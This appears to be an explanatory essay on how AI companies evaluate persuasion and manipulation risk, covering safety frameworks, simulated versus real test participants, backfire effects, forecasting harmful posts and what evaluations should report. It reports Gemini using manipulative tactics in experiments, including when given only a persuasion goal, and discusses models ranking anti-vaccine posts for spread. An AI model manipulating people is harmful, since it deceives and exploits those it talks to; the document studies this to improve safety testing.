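In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, but persuasion alone can no longer trigger that rule. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its usage rules.

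The risk has since reappeared in a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It lists harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It describes increasingly dangerous levels of capability for the other three risks but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address this risk better than testing them beforehand.

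Akbulut and colleagues say that the EU's AI Act and voluntary code both define harmful manipulation largely by its outcomes, and that the Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. They argue that companies should also count attempts at manipulation, because a company can observe a model's behaviour before release but not its eventual effects on society.

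In 2024, Anthropic published a method for measuring how persuasive its models are, and Claude Opus 4.5 did well in FAR.AI's test. Neither the method nor the test result commits the company to holding back a model that is too persuasive.

### When the simulated target is wrong

An evaluation that uses simulated targets can get both the size of a model's effect and the ranking of models wrong. Here is an invented example in which a company considers an average shift of 10 points dangerous:

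| | Real people | Target that agrees too easily | Target that resists too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which gives good arguments | 12 | 16 | 6 |
| Model B, which repeats itself and applies pressure | 4 | 20 | 2 |

With real people, only model A is dangerous. Testing on the agreeable target makes both models look dangerous, B more so than A. Testing on the resistant target puts them in the right order but makes both look safe. Making both look safe is the worse error for safety, because the company might release model A without the safeguards it needs.

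If a simulated target exaggerated every model's effect by the same factor, the company could adjust its threshold to compensate, but no single adjustment can correct a change in the models' ranking. The ranking did change in the PersuasionTrace study, where a persuader that just repeated one sentence outranked most leading models against ordinary simulated targets but came last against a target with explicitly modelled beliefs.

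The target can also affect how the persuader behaves. Akbulut and colleagues had a model play the participant in some policy conversations. When told to manipulate, Gemini used manipulative tactics in 64.5% of its responses to these simulated participants and 30.3% of its responses to real people. When given only a goal, it used them in 22.3% of its responses to simulated participants and 8.8% of its responses to real people.

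The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants converse. The prompts may also have contributed, because the researchers could tell Gemini to be more aggressive when no real person would read its messages. Whatever the cause, a count of tactics from simulated conversations would have made Gemini look more than twice as manipulative as it was with people.

Some simulated participants were also instructed to tend to accept Gemini's suggestions, and others to tend to challenge them. This helps show how a model reacts to different kinds of people. But if an evaluation used these participants to measure how often persuasion succeeds, its average would depend on how many resistant ones the researchers included. They would have to take that proportion from data on real people.

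### Reactions that a private conversation cannot show

Backlash can also come from the public as a whole. Suppose a campaign's chatbot persuades people in a laboratory, but journalists then reveal who is behind it, politicians condemn it, and many people who never used it turn against its cause. An evaluation that measures one person's opinion after one conversation can't detect this. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their study only partly addresses effects on groups and society.

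There is some evidence that a model's reputation affects how persuasive it is. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a survey experiment on Americans from late 2025 and early 2026, in which a model was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased. Most evaluations use a chatbot that participants have no particular reason to distrust, so they may overstate how persuasive a chatbot known to be partisan would be.

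This limit on a campaign's power applies less to covert operations, because people cannot react to a source they don't know about. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several covert influence operations and notes that their operators typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Exposure might cause a backlash, but a safety assessment shouldn't assume it will happen.

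Some campaigns aim to provoke backlash. An operator who wants to divide a country might publish a message that pleases one party and enrages the other. Because the two parties' opinions can shift in opposite directions and cancel out, an evaluation that scores the message only by its average effect might rate it as harmless, even though it did what the operator wanted.

Simulated populations are not yet a good way to fill this gap, because whether they agree or polarise depends so much on the model and the instructions. OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release is reasonable, since a campaign's effects depend on its audience, its accounts and what opponents do. But monitoring starts only once the model is in use, and a company can't monitor people who run an open-weight model on their own computers. Finding an operation also doesn't show how many people it persuaded. A company therefore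 needs to test models before release as well as monitor them afterwards, because the two methods provide different information.

### Harm that averages hide

Google DeepMind's measures of success would miss most backfires within individual conversations. If someone rates a policy at 40 and drops to 10 after Gemini argues for it, the study counts this as a belief that did not flip, just as if the person had stayed at 40.

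The same applies to how the study measures actions. Each person saw a petition that matched their final opinion, but the study counts a signature as a success only if the petition matches Gemini's goal. Someone who was so annoyed that they signed a petition for the other side would count the same as someone who signed nothing.

Akbulut and colleagues asked for everyone's opinion before and after, so they wouldn't need a new experiment to calculate how many people moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. They could then compare Gemini with the cards on this measure. To find out whether either caused backfire, they would also need a group that received no message.

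An average can also hide a model's large influence on a few people. A one-point rise could mean that everyone moved by one point, or that 2% of people moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. The difference hardly matters if the topic is a tax on sugary drinks, but the second result is far more alarming if the topic is political violence.

### Forecasting as a dangerous capability

A model could be dangerous by helping a person choose what to say, even if it never talks to the audience itself. Hewitt and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 on the archive of American experiments, also found that it could rank anti-vaccine posts by how much harm they would do. A health agency could use the ranking to decide which posts to answer first, but someone who wanted to discourage vaccination could use it to decide which posts to spread.

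Forecasts do not have to be very accurate to be useful for choosing effective posts. Suppose someone has 100 possible posts, and a model's forecasts have a correlation of only 0.3 with the posts' real effects. The post with the highest forecast would, on average, be about 0.75 standard deviations more effective than a post picked at random. If the standard deviation of the effects is two points, that is a gain of 1.5 points for almost no effort.

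In *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions*, simulated users scored 0.29 at predicting how Serbian participants would react to posts, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The paper similarly warns that even weak predictions could matter if someone used thousands of simulated users, because the method needs no training data and little expertise. But adding simulated users would not help if the model consistently misjudges how a particular group will react.

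Better forecasts of backfire would help a ministry, which could drop a message that would harden opposition to vaccines, but they would also help a manipulator, who could avoid messages that backfire or look for ones that provoke people.

It is hard to say whether a ministry or an anonymous operator would gain more from forecasts of these effects. Advance warning is especially valuable to a ministry because it may get only one chance to address the public and has to answer for its failures. An anonymous operator can publish many messages, see which ones work and abandon the rest, so it may need forecasts less. On the other hand, an operator who only wants to divide people doesn't care whom a message offends, while a ministry has to find one that works without alienating anyone. Companies should measure this capability instead of assuming that it is mainly defensive.

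Vaccaro and colleagues propose a method for evaluating other dangerous capabilities that would work here too. It compares people using ordinary tools such as search engines, people using the model, and the model alone. Each would predict which messages from a set of unpublished experiments had backfired. If people identify three of ten backfires with ordinary tools and six with the model, using the model has doubled the number they find. The evaluation would also have to count false alarms, the messages wrongly predicted to backfire.

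### Where simulation is still useful

Human experiments are expensive, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a large one can take months, while companies release new models much more often than such studies can be completed. By the time the results arrive, people may be using a different model. A company can run thousands of simulated conversations overnight and repeat them after every change to the model.

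Simulation also avoids exposing people to harm. Google DeepMind's participants discussed invented funds and supplements, then watched a video explaining the experiment and took a quiz on it. These precautions would not make it acceptable to test whether a model can talk real people into violence. With simulated participants, researchers can study what the model says and how it responds to objections, even if they can't trust the opinions those participants end up with.

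Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using results from human studies of older models to predict the risk from new ones. Researchers would collect each older model's scores on standard benchmarks and its measured effect on people, then fit an equation relating the two. To predict a new model's effect, they would need only its benchmark scores. They would run a human study if the predicted effect was too high, and otherwise only as an occasional check.

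The same approach could use results from simulated targets, but it has two weaknesses. Few models have been tested in large human studies, so an equation fitted to them will probably be unreliable. The equation could also fail on the most important case, a model that persuades people in a new way. If it underestimates how persuasive that model is, companies won't run a human study unless they happen to select the model for a check. Companies should therefore choose some models at random for human testing, and always test those that represent a large advance.

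Simulated answers can also make a human experiment more precise if researchers use real answers to correct them. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) offers software that helps researchers decide how to divide their budget between real and simulated answers. A safety test needs enough human participants to detect a dangerous effect even if the simulated answers turn out to be useless.

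### What an evaluation should report

Much of the information missing from current evaluations would fit in a small table. In this invented example, a model argues for a policy, and everyone rates their support from 0 to 100 before and after:

| | No message | Flip cards | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change towards the model's position | 0 | +4 | +6 |
| Moved at least 10 points towards it | 12% | 25% | 36% |
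| Moved at least 10 points away from it | 12% | 13% | 18% |
| Moved at least 10 points away, among people who distrust AI | 12% | 13% | 27% |
| Average change after one month | 0 | +2 | +2 |

The average shows only that the model is somewhat more persuasive than the cards, while the third row shows that it also pushes some people away. Since 12% move that far without any message, the model must have caused at least 6% of people to move away. The true share could be higher, because the model may also have stopped some people who would otherwise have moved away.

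An experiment would need about 900 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference between 12% and 18%. Google DeepMind's policy test had about 1,200 people in each group, but only about 400 in each country. It could have detected a backfire of this size across the three countries combined, but not reliably in any one of them.

Subgroup results often show false backfires, so researchers should name the subgroups they will analyse, such as people who distrust AI, before collecting data, and report the results for all of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes could register these plans confidentially, since publishing them might help people misuse the models.

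They also recommend reporting how many times better people do with a model than without it, and give a fivefold improvement as an example of a worrying effect. That would be a poor threshold for persuasion, because the cards in Google DeepMind's investment test flipped 35% of beliefs, so even a model that flipped every belief would be less than three times as effective. Evaluations of persuasion should set thresholds in percentage points instead.

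A company that relies on simulated targets should publish the same table for them beside the one for people. It should also test a deliberately weak persuader on them, such as one that repeats a single sentence. A simulated target that changes its stated opinion in response is unsuitable for the evaluation, even if its replies seem natural.

Testers should also check whether results on safe topics predict results on more serious ones. Google DeepMind found that success on one topic did not predict success on another, so an experiment on supplements may reveal little about political or religious convictions. King writes that the company is exploring how to test persuasion on deeply held beliefs ethically.

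Follow-up measurements are the hardest item to provide. Google DeepMind measured opinions only immediately after the conversation, although the effects of persuasion often fade, and people may become resentful later if they learn that a chatbot was manipulating them. Researchers normally explain the deception as soon as the experiment ends, so a later follow-up partly measures the effect of the explanation. Delaying the explanation for a month would leave people with beliefs the researchers had deliberately distorted. One compromise is to delay it only for conversations that use accurate arguments on low-risk topics, and to explain manipulative ones immediately.
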